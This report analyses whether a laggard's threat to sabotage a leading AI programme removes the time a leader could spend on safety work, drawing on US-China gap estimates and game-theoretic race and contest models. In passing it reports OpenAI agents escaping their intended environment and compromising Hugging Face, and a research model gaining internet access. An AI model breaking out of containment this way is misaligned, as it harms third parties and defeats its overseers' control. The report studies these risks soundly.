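# Whether threats of sabotage erase the safety margin of a large AI lead

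## What counts as a lead, as sabotage and as a pause

Artificial intelligence companies, and the governments behind them, compete to build the most capable systems first. Many people who worry about AI safety consider this competition dangerous, because a rival can catch up while a developer tests a model and studies how it might go wrong. A large lead seems to solve this problem, since a developer a year ahead of everyone else could spend some months on safety work and still finish first.

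One objection is that a large lead is itself dangerous. A rival that expects never to close the gap may damage the leader's programme while it still can. On one view, the leader must then keep racing or use up its lead on guards, backups and secrecy, leaving little for safety. On another view, a leader that expects an attack if it continues may prefer to stop. Both views apply only if the leader has time to spare and the rival can do enough damage to matter.

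The argument from sabotage differs from the more familiar worry that whoever slows down will lose first place. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent voiced this worry in early September 2026, arguing that America cannot pause because China won't, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A long enough lead addresses this worry but not the argument from sabotage, which if anything gets stronger as the lead grows.

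### Leads in time, in chips and in use

In this report, a lead is the number of months a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. The leader is the developer or state in front, and the laggard is its nearest pursuer. The safety margin is the part of the lead that the leader can use for slower, safer development without losing first place.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both sides normally move at the same speed. The lead shrinks by a month for every month the leader stops, and by half a month for every month it works at half speed. The leader could therefore stop for just under six months, or work at half speed for just under a year, and still be ahead. If an act of sabotage sets the leader's progress back by four months (its setback), two months of lead remain. The calculation is harder for real programmes, not least because the laggard's speed depends partly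 on what it can copy from the leader.

A lead in models differs from a lead in computing power and from a lead in deployment, meaning how much AI an economy, a government or an army actually uses. The United States and China show how far the three can diverge. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026, and 2% as much in 2027. Yet it describes the lead of American models as "at least several months". Anthropic also warns that a government with slightly worse models could come out ahead by fitting them into its economy and security services faster. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and favours tighter export controls, so its account of why the gap in models is so small (talent, loopholes in the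 controls, and copying) deserves more caution than the chip figures.

The distinction matters because the lead that a rival fears may not be the lead that gives the leader time for safety work. That time comes from being months ahead in model capability, whereas a twenty-five-fold disadvantage in chips might persuade a laggard that it will never catch up.

A lead can also be measured between companies or between the United States and China. Leads among companies are short. Globaia, which charts the Epoch Capabilities Index (a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from more than fifty benchmarks), counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one laboratory to another, so each holder kept it for under four months on average. The gap between the two countries has been wider and steadier. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from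 the United States, and that Chinese models were between four and 14 months behind, with an average of seven.

### How far ahead the United States is

The US government's own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), runs each model on benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics. It then applies item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to give each model a single ability score and each task a difficulty. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model 120 points ahead of another has about twice the other's odds of solving a given task. To convert scores into months, one finds the American model with the nearest score and counts the time between the two releases.

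In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in this way and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from July, found it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025. The gap was smaller in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.2 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute independently reached the same result. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute placed leading open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

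In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, in one popular ranking of text models, and that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. But a preliminary joint evaluation by government testers, limited to cybersecurity, found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A lead can evidently be a few weeks on one kind of task and much longer on another.

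Percentages add to the confusion. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, put the gap at about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These are differences in test scores, which bunch together once a test becomes too easy. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, but 41.7% against 78% on a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language. An average made up mostly of mathematics scores would therefore show hardly any gap.

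For late 2026 the evidence is thinner. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of four months by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Epoch AI also puts the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones since January at four months. That is a fair stand-in for the gap between the countries, since Chinese firms made several of the year's strongest open-weight models. In December EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had matched the level of an unnamed American model within 93 days. On a separate index the same Kimi model scored 46 or 47, which is 11 to 12 points, or about a fifth, below the leaders.

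Most of these estimates fall between three and eight months, which seems a reasonable working range. But evaluators mostly compare released models, and in September OpenAI disclosed that it had an unreleased model more powerful than its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The estimates also measure how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now, whereas a lead as defined above is the time the laggard still needs to catch up. That could be longer if chip shortages slow the laggard down. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, projects a possible nine-month gap.

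Anthropic would like a lead of 12 to 24 months. Only the widest gap in Epoch AI's record falls in that range, so a "large lead" between the two countries is still mostly something people plan for.

### Damage, theft and embargo

Sabotage is deliberate damage to a rival's AI programme. It can be covert or open, digital or physical, and includes both a hidden intrusion that corrupts a training run and a missile strike on a data centre. Either side can commit it, but the argument mostly concerns a laggard attacking a leader.

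Stealing a model shrinks the lead, as sabotage does, but it moves the laggard forward instead of setting the leader back, and the leader's programme keeps running. The most discussed form of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of a better one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that found increasingly sophisticated use of American models for this purpose. Anthropic speaks of "distillation attacks", but distillation does not damage the American models. A laggard that relies partly on copying even has a reason to want the leader's programme to keep working, at least until it believes the leader is about to become impossible to catch.

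Export controls slow a rival by withholding goods, such as advanced chips, without damaging anything it already has. They are mainly a tool of the leader, and they can lengthen a lead without speeding up the leader's own work. War is broader than sabotage because it involves sustained fighting between states, usually over much more than AI. An open strike on a data centre may start a war or form part of one. If an army hits a data centre in the middle of a war to cut communications, the strike may damage AI work, but it is little evidence of whether states attack rivals for being ahead in AI.

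### Threats and promises

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later. It differs from a pre-emptive attack, in which the attacker expects to be attacked at any moment. A preventive attacker may be in no immediate danger, but it acts because it expects its position to worsen the longer it waits.

A laggard would most fear a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means enough superiority to impose one's will on every rival and to keep that superiority. People disagree about whether a lead in AI could provide this. Bessent talks as if it could: "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." Anthropic expects a continuing contest with no finish line. A laggard that agrees with Bessent has far more reason to attack than one that expects the contest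 to continue.

Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from starting something. Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, is a threat meant to make someone stop or undo something already under way. Strategists generally think compellence is harder, because the target has to back down visibly. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the proposal that rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. But frontier development is already under way, so threatening a leader to make it halt is compellence, even if it is called deterrence.

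Every threat of either kind also includes an assurance that the threatener will hold back if the target complies. A leader that expects sabotage whether or not it pauses gains no protection by pausing. The leader would also want some confidence that its rival will not use the pause to overtake it.

### Stopping, slowing and being stopped

A pause is a complete but temporary stop to a specified activity, usually training more capable models. In a slowdown, the activity continues at a lower rate, for instance because the developer moves staff and chips to safety research or tests each model for longer before building the next. Which term fits depends on how much of the organisation one looks at. In August 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response. This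 was a pause for the projects concerned, but closer to a slowdown for the company as a whole.

A delay forced by sabotage differs from a voluntary pause of the same length. A developer that chooses to pause keeps its models, chips and staff, and can use them all for safety work. After sabotage, the same staff may be repairing machines and hunting for intruders, so a month of delay does not amount to a month of safety work and could easily produce none. A pause under threat falls between the two, because the leader chooses it, but does so out of fear of an attack and perhaps on the rival's terms.

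These distinctions began to matter in practice in September 2026, when senior people at the laboratories began publicly asking for a slower pace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring (getting AI systems to pursue their makers' intended goals, and noticing when they don't) well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a real loss of control was possible unless people acted.

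Axios described executives and researchers who felt unable to slow down safely on their own and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. That is understandable, because the leads between companies are short. A laboratory a few weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor has almost no safety margin of its own, however far behind the Chinese laboratories may be. The leading American developers can use their lead of months over China for safety work only if someone can hold them all to the same pace.

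## How a large lead could pay for safety work

The case for using a lead for safety work has four premises: the lead is real, the leader knows about it, the leader wants to use it for safety, and the laggard cannot overtake while the leader slows down. None of these involves sabotage, and the case needs to be tested on those terms first, because an attacker can only take away a safety margin the leader already had.

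Theft and distillation can make a lead smaller than it looks. But a laggard that has been copying the leader's models has less to copy once the leader stops releasing them, so its progress may also slow during a pause. It is hard to say by how much, because no leader has yet paused for long enough to show it.

A leader may also be unsure how large its lead is. Suppose it thinks the lead is equally likely to be four months or 12. The average is eight months, but if it stops for six, it has a 50% chance of losing first place. To be sure of staying ahead, it has to stop for less than four months, so if the true lead is 12 months, it does less safety work than it had time for.

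### What the laggard does when the leader slows down

Critics of a pause mostly dispute the premise that the leader could pause without being overtaken. The American Enterprise Institute, for example, warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That outcome depends on how the laggard responds, which economists and philosophers have modeled.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the oldest of the three models discussed here. In it, the size of the lead determines how careful the leader can be and still win. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes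 a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the next by a gap Δ. In equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own, the best team wins and its safety level is

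s = Δ / e (or 1, if the gap is larger than the enmity)

The formula comes from the laggard's temptation to gamble. To overtake a leader working at safety s, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of avoiding a disaster. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). The laggard has no reason to gamble when s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), or equivalently when s is no greater than Δ / e. The leader picks the highest safety level that meets this condition. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.6. With an enmity of 1, the same gap supports a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

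A gap of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution, so if complete precautions delay a project by 12 months, a gap of 0.3 is a lead of 3.6 months. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader spends 7.2 months on safety, twice its lead, and still wins because the laggard also takes precautions, which delay it by 3.6 months. Each month the leader stops for safety shortens its lead by a full month only if the laggard takes no precautions, which in this model happens at an enmity of 1.

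Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. Under their formulas, there is no risk of disaster if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. The risk is one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and five in twelve if everyone knows everything. Most of the risk comes from close races, where both teams cut precautions because they can see they are nearly level. In a quarter of all races between such teams, the gap is at least 1, and the leader takes complete precautions even when both capabilities are known. The result is therefore a much stronger argument against publicising a narrow lead than against knowing about a wide one.

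A more recent paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. The model puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, if a racing state wins, and at zero if a pausing state wins. A pausing state can still win, but less often, so the "pause" is really a slowdown. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the model is simple enough for anyone to rerun with other numbers.

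The size of the gap and how bad a catastrophe would be determine which of four "worlds" the two states end up in. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Preemption, both race, mostly because they are nearly level and each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. In Trust, each would pause if it were sure the other would too, and would otherwise race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, but despite the name, neither subverts or sabotages the other. This last world is the most relevant to a leader that wants to slow down alone.

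Subversion occurs when the cost of catastrophe, C, falls between two thresholds:

(sW / (1 − s)) × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 ≤ C < (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − exp(−B)) × P − 1

s is the safety level of a racing state (0.85), and W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning the winner takes everything. P is the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. B measures how much racing helps against a rival that pauses. It equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Above the left-hand threshold, the leader would rather pause even if the laggard races. Below the right-hand threshold, the laggard would rather race even if the leader pauses.

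Roussel and colleagues use W = 1 and σ = 0.1 for a pair of well-informed enemies. With those settings and a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both race. The thresholds are about 1.35 and 3.56 times the value of winning safely. Both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is below the lower threshold, and both pause if it is above the upper one. In between, only the leader pauses, which lowers its chance of winning from 88% to 62% and the chance of catastrophe from 15% to just under 6%.

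This leader slows down even though the laggard might well overtake it, so the fourth premise is stronger than the argument needs. A leader that fears a catastrophe enough will consider some risk of losing first place worth taking. But all the remaining danger in this example comes from the laggard, which is still racing and wins 38% of the time.

With the same settings, Subversion disappears when the gap is below about 0.13, because a leader that close to its rival won't pause if the laggard races, and the laggard would still race if the leader paused. At a gap of 0.3, the leader pauses even if it considers a catastrophe no worse than losing. This supports the idea that a large lead can leave time for safety work. However, the states choose only once, and Roussel and colleagues expect that a leader able to reconsider would pause only until further safety work was worth less to it than getting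 ahead of its rival.

### A leader that lets its rival catch up

Real developers can change speed from month to month and respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, models this with two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits could strike at any moment, and the rate at which disasters strike (the hazard) tends to rise with the firm's distance above the threshold.

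The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In the first, both firms race forever. In the second, called the pacing profile, the laggard races until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, but then stops until either safety or the laggard catches up with it. Once the firms are level, both race if safety is too far behind for waiting to be worthwhile. Otherwise, they wait for safety to catch up and then advance together at the same speed as safety.

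Whether either pattern holds depends on the hazard, summarised as one "effective" rate. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. A firm that slows down from 1 to g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) if its rival slows down too, and (1 − g)α if it slows down alone. These two costs are the boundaries between three regions:

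| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing holds, and firms that start level at the safety threshold cannot pace for ever |
| Between the two boundaries | Both racing and pacing hold |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing holds, and racing everywhere does not |

In the middle region, whether the leader paces or races depends on what it expects the laggard to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the laggard has 0.10. Suppose the laggard will race for ever, whatever the leader does. If the leader paces until the laggard draws level and then races, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is only about 1.5%, but the leader still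 does better by racing. If the laggard will instead slow down once it catches up, the same leader with the same lead does better by pacing.

A leader that paces in this sense gives up its whole lead. It lets its rival catch up and the two stay level from then on, which is different from slowing down for a few months and still finishing first. A company that cares about profits might accept this, but a government that expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage probably would not. The model includes nothing like that advantage, since it has no finish line and a firm's profits always depend more on its own progress than on its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but I expect the comparison to fail because the model leaves this advantage out.

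If safety is far enough behind, the leader in the pacing profile does not slow down at all, so its lead goes unused when it is most needed. The wait would be long, the leader's existing models would remain dangerous throughout, and the leader would give up too much growth.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder still. In an extension of the model, each firm sees its rival's capability only after a delay L, when the rival deploys what it has built. A firm that secretly races during that time gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can react. With g = 0.5, a six-month delay gives it a three-month lead. In the middle region, firms keep to the agreed pace because cheating would set off a race, but a long enough delay makes cheating worthwhile anyway. Pacing holds under any delay if the hazard is high enough, and fails even with a short delay if the hazard is low. Fudenberg and Koh suggest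 that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work.

This looks like the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information. Teams in their model choose only once, so a team that knows a rival's capability uses that knowledge only to decide how many precautions to drop. When firms can respond to each other, each one's knowledge also discourages the other from speeding up. Developers do respond to each other, so the more recent result seems the better guide to a long race. The older result may still describe a final sprint, when there is no time left to react.

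### Whether leaders spend their leads

In all three models, a leader slows down when that serves its interests. There is little evidence of what companies actually do, and most of it comes from OpenAI in 2026. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as Axios reported at the time. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says that frontier training has since run without live internet access, and that a model must pass one review before staff can use it outside research and another before release.

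The two pauses add up to less than four weeks. Both were responses to accidents, and OpenAI would have had reason to pause even without a lead, so they are weak evidence that a leader will choose to use its lead for safety. But they do count against the idea that competition makes any pause impossible, since OpenAI halted its most advanced work for 11 days without a treaty or a promise from its rivals. It also had better containment when it resumed.

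September's public calls for a slower pace are even weaker evidence, because a company gives up less by asking the whole frontier to slow down than by slowing down alone. Company leaders did back the calls, though. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made such a call, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

The clearest plan for a leader that slows down alone is Plan C, "Burn the Lead", from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which a group of forecasters published in July 2026. *AI 2040* advises against Plan C, which is one of four alternatives it compares with the plan it recommends, an international deal called Plan A. In Plan C, AI is about to take over AI research entirely, and the United States uses up its lead by pausing for a few months to work on alignment and on ways of controlling its systems. The United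 States does not sabotage China and has no verified agreement with it. The leading companies resist the pause, so the government has to apply political pressure.

The group considers Plan C better than an all-out race but still a bad plan, for three reasons. A few months is probably too little time for the safety work. Even if that work produces systems that do what their makers intend, a very small number of people would control them. The risk of a third world war would also be too high.

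Researchers disagree widely about how much each extra month would improve the chances of success, which affects how serious the shortage of time is. Plan C looks much better if a few months of work with nearly superhuman AI would solve most of the problem than if the problem needs a decade. Plan A allows for a decade, which is far longer than any lead anyone has measured. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, describes ten cautious years in which developers solve alignment before superintelligence arrives in 2040.

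A pause might not remove the risk of war. A leader with a 12-month lead that pauses for three months is still nine months ahead, and its rival has no guarantee about what happens when work resumes. The rival could see a pause just before superintelligence as its last chance to act.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that the situation in Plan C will arise. It does not expect whoever wins the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone to reduce the risk of extinction. The OpenAI pauses are a small reason to doubt the prediction about slowing down, but the prediction about leads fits the current evidence well, at least for companies.

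### What an attack would take from the margin

Sabotage adds a cost that none of the three models includes. The following calculation is this report's own illustration, with invented figures:

Margin = lead − reserve − months lost to defence − (chance of successful sabotage × setback)

The reserve is the part of the lead that the leader refuses to give up, because it isn't sure how far ahead it is and wants to finish clearly in front. Months lost to defence are the delay that hardening causes. Suppose the reserve is three months, defence takes two, and there is a 30% chance of a successful attack, which would set the leader back nine months. The table compares a lead of 12 months with one of seven, Epoch AI's average for the gap between American and Chinese models.

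| Months | Lead of 12 | Lead of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| After reserve and defence | 7 | 2 |
| Expected loss to sabotage (0.3 × 9) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Expected margin | 4.3 | −0.7 |
| Margin if the attack succeeds | −2 | −7 |

With a 12-month lead, the leader can expect to have 4.3 months for safety work. If the attack succeeds, the leader is still one month ahead, but its margin is −2 months because it wanted to keep a three-month reserve, which leaves no time for safety work. With a seven-month lead, the expected margin is already slightly negative, and a successful attack puts the laggard four months ahead.

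The average lead of 4.3 months is a poor guide to planning because the leader will end up either seven months ahead or two months behind. If it has already used 4.3 months for safety work when the attack comes, it ends up 3.3 months behind its rival. It could save those months until the danger has passed, but they would do nothing for safety in the meantime. Doing the work early means that an attack on a data centre can't undo what researchers have already learned, but they would be studying models less like the dangerous ones.

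Slowing down might also make an attack less likely. If it cut the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 10%, the expected loss would fall from 4.5 months to 0.9. The leader could then slow down by the 3.6-month difference without reducing its expected lead. If slowing down didn't change the laggard's plans, the expected loss would stay at 4.5 months. Later sections examine why a laggard would attack, how large setbacks have been, what defence requires and whether restraint lowers the threat.

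### Losing the margin and raising the risk

A leader's loss of its safety margin does not necessarily make the world less safe right away, because some safety work continues during a forced delay. Researchers can study models that survived the attack, and universities, government testers and other companies can continue their work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. If saboteurs stopped a leader with a 12-month lead for nine months, the frontier would not move during that time, because the laggard would need longer to reach it. With g = 0.5, the safety threshold would rise by four and a half months' worth of capability. This is probably an overestimate, because some real safety research needs the leader's own chips and staff, which repairs may tie up.

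The danger comes after an attack, when the leader resumes work with its rival close behind. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how much safety could be lost. If complete precautions take 12 months, a leader with a 12-month lead has time for all of them. A nine-month setback cuts that lead to three months, a gap of 0.25 in the formula. The leader's safety level then falls from 1 to 0.5 at an enmity of 0.5, and to 0.25 at an enmity of 1. An attack would probably also raise enmity.

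Whether sabotage makes AI development safer or more dangerous depends on how the leader reacts. If it accepts the lost months and keeps its precautions, the delay could even improve safety. But it might instead test less to make up the time. If the attack puts the laggard ahead, the laggard's precautions matter more than the former leader's, and a state that damages its rival to win is unlikely to stop for safety work once it is ahead.

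## Why contestants sabotage whoever is ahead

The safety margin calculated above depends heavily on the chance of an attack, which the example assumed to be 30%. A laggard will attack only if it expects to gain. Economists have studied that gain since the 1980s in ordinary settings, such as employees competing for the same promotion. They call such a competition a contest, in which people spend effort or money to win a prize and nobody gets back what they spent.

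*Sabotage in Contests*, a research survey by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), starts from the labour economist Edward Lazear's 1989 definition of sabotage as any costly action by one worker that harms another's output. A contest rewards rank, so people can move up either by doing better or by making their rivals do worse. Extra damage is worthwhile as long as the added chance of winning, multiplied by the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes, exceeds the cost of inflicting it. Lazear concluded that employers who fear sabotage should narrow the prize gap, although this also gives people less reason to work.

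### Three or more contestants

A saboteur with several rivals has to choose a target. Suppose a laggard has a 10% chance of outperforming the leader and a 40% chance of outperforming the runner-up. If those chances are independent, it has a 4% chance of beating both. Knocking out the runner-up raises its chance of winning to 10%, while knocking out the leader raises it to 40%. Sabotaging the runner-up helps much less because the laggard would probably still lose to the leader.

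Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, proved that even when the damage is small, a saboteur always gains more by targeting whichever rival has the better chance of winning. In the simplest version of the model, if the contestants aren't too unequal, sabotage leaves everyone with the same chance of winning, and the most able contestants may prefer not to enter.

Chen's *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (2003) also found that abler people attract more attacks. But in Chen's model each further attack on the same victim does less damage, so, as Münster notes, the strongest contestant doesn't always suffer the most sabotage. Something similar could happen in AI, since attacking a data centre that is already offline achieves little.

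An attack on the leader also helps the laggards who took no part in it. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, therefore concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, occurring mainly when there are few contestants. In a large field, each laggard would rather let someone else attack, and gains more from working harder, which improves its position against everyone at once. There is little direct evidence for this. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention an experiment in which group size made no difference, but each act of sabotage in it harmed all of the saboteur's opponents, so none of them could benefit from an attack on someone else.

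The AI race is nearly a two-way contest between the United States and China. The laggard in such a contest can't leave sabotage to anyone else, and it keeps the whole benefit of an attack. Having many competitors may partly protect a leading company from sabotage, but a leading state with one serious rival lacks that protection.

With two contestants, however, the laggard's reason to attack is less obvious. Delaying either side by a week changes the gap by a week, so a little sabotage raises the leader's chance of winning as much as it would raise the laggard's. One explanation is that the stronger side gets more out of its own productive work and so puts less into sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler take this explanation from a 2013 study of German football by Deutscher and colleagues. Another explanation is that large attacks work differently from small ones.

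### Small damage and a single large blow

In an example with invented figures, the leader's final advantage over the laggard equals its present lead in weeks plus luck, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 weeks. The laggard wins if the total is below zero.

One week of damage changes the result only if the leader would otherwise have won by less than a week. The chance of this is roughly the height of the bell curve at the size of the lead, which is 0.040 when the two are level, 0.024 at a lead of 10 weeks and 0.005 at 20. The table compares this with a single act of sabotage that sets the leader back 20 weeks.

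| Lead in weeks | Gain to the laggard from one week of damage (percentage points) | Laggard's chance with no attack | Laggard's chance after a 20-week blow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 50% | 98% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 16% | 84% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 40 | 0.001 | Almost 0 | 2% |

A large lead discourages small acts of sabotage for the same reason it discourages effort. A laggard 20 weeks behind gains only half a percentage point from setting the leader back a week, the same as it would gain from working a week faster.

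A large blow can be worthwhile even when small damage is not. If the leader is 20 weeks ahead, a blow that sets it back 20 weeks raises the laggard's chance of winning from 2% to 50%. The laggard gains most when the lead is 10 weeks, half the size of the blow, where its chance rises by 68 percentage points. At 40 weeks, the same blow achieves almost nothing. A lead is therefore safe only if it exceeds what one blow can remove, with enough left to cover bad luck. Against a 20-week blow, the leader needs a lead of 40 weeks, or about nine months, to keep the laggard's chance down to 2%. Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months, or about 30 weeks. With a lead of that size, the same blow would leave the laggard with a 16% chance.

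When blows are large, the laggard also has more reason to attack than the leader does. If a leader who is 20 weeks ahead sets the laggard back another 20 weeks, the leader's chance of winning rises only from 98% to nearly 100%. A 20-week blow against the leader raises the laggard's chance by about 21 times as much.

### Whether it still pays to get ahead

The threat of sabotage means the leader gives up more by working on safety, even before anyone attacks. With a 20-week lead, moving one week faster gains the leader only half a percentage point, so it gives up little by spending that week on safety. If it expects sabotage to cut its lead to 10 weeks, the extra week gains it 2.4 points, about 4.5 times as much. An even chance of losing all 20 weeks or none has nearly the same effect, making the extra week about 4.2 times as valuable.

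The leader may also overestimate the threat of sabotage. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Competition penalty*, found that observers expect competitors to sabotage each other more than they actually do. A government with good intelligence about its rival might predict better than those observers, but a leader that made the same error would tend to move faster than necessary.

All this assumes that the chance of an attack doesn't depend on the size of the lead. If getting ahead provokes an attack, a contestant may prefer to stay behind. Gürtler and Münster (2009), in *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, modelled three players who compete over two rounds for one prize. In each round, a player can take a step forward for free and can also pay a small fee to push one rival a step back.

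A player who enters the final round one step ahead of two tied rivals is certain to lose, because both push the leader back. A player two steps ahead wins half the time. A player three steps ahead is out of reach, so the rivals don't attack. If all three players start level, they stand still in the first round, even though moving forward takes no effort. The game has other equilibria, including one in which everyone moves forward from the start, but Gürtler and Münster find them less plausible.

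This result needs at least three players, a single prize, standings that everyone can see and no way to build an unbeatable lead in the first round. With two players, each one works and sabotages in every round. The result therefore applies better to several companies at about the same level than to the United States and China. If racing is dangerous, a standstill would also be less of a loss in AI than in an office. Chowdhury and Gürtler make a similar point about lobbying, where effort is mostly wasted and the fear of sabotage can leave everyone better off.

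Fear of attack can speed a leader up or slow it down, depending on how much each extra week of lead raises the chance of attack. In the two-party illustration, the leader is 20 weeks ahead and faces a 50% chance of an attack that would set it back 20 weeks. Another week of lead would normally raise its chance of winning by 2.3 percentage points. But if that week also raises the chance of attack by more than 4.7 percentage points, the leader is better off without it.

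A laggard that cares only about winning would do the opposite. The table shows that it gains less and less from setting the leader back 20 weeks once the lead exceeds 10 weeks, so the leader could make itself safer by pulling further ahead. A state that fears what the winner will do to it has a different reason to strike, which research on preventive war covers.

### Evidence from laboratories and sport

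Saboteurs usually hide what they do, so most of the evidence comes from experiments and sports with referees. In *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (2004, journal version 2007), Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues put 90 students in Bonn into fixed groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round, the students could first pay a small fee to raise either rival's costs. They then bought chances in a draw that paid the winner 1,500 units of play money and the others 500. Some students, the favourites, paid less for each chance than the others, the underdogs.

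In groups with one favourite and two underdogs, the favourite was sabotaged at 74% of opportunities and the underdogs at 58%. Much of this gap arose because favourites sabotaged less, so it is not clear evidence that people target the leader. Underdogs sabotaged each other 67% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 74% rate at which they sabotaged the favourite. Favourites still won 43% of the rounds, compared with 28% for each underdog, so sabotage reduced their advantage but did not remove it.

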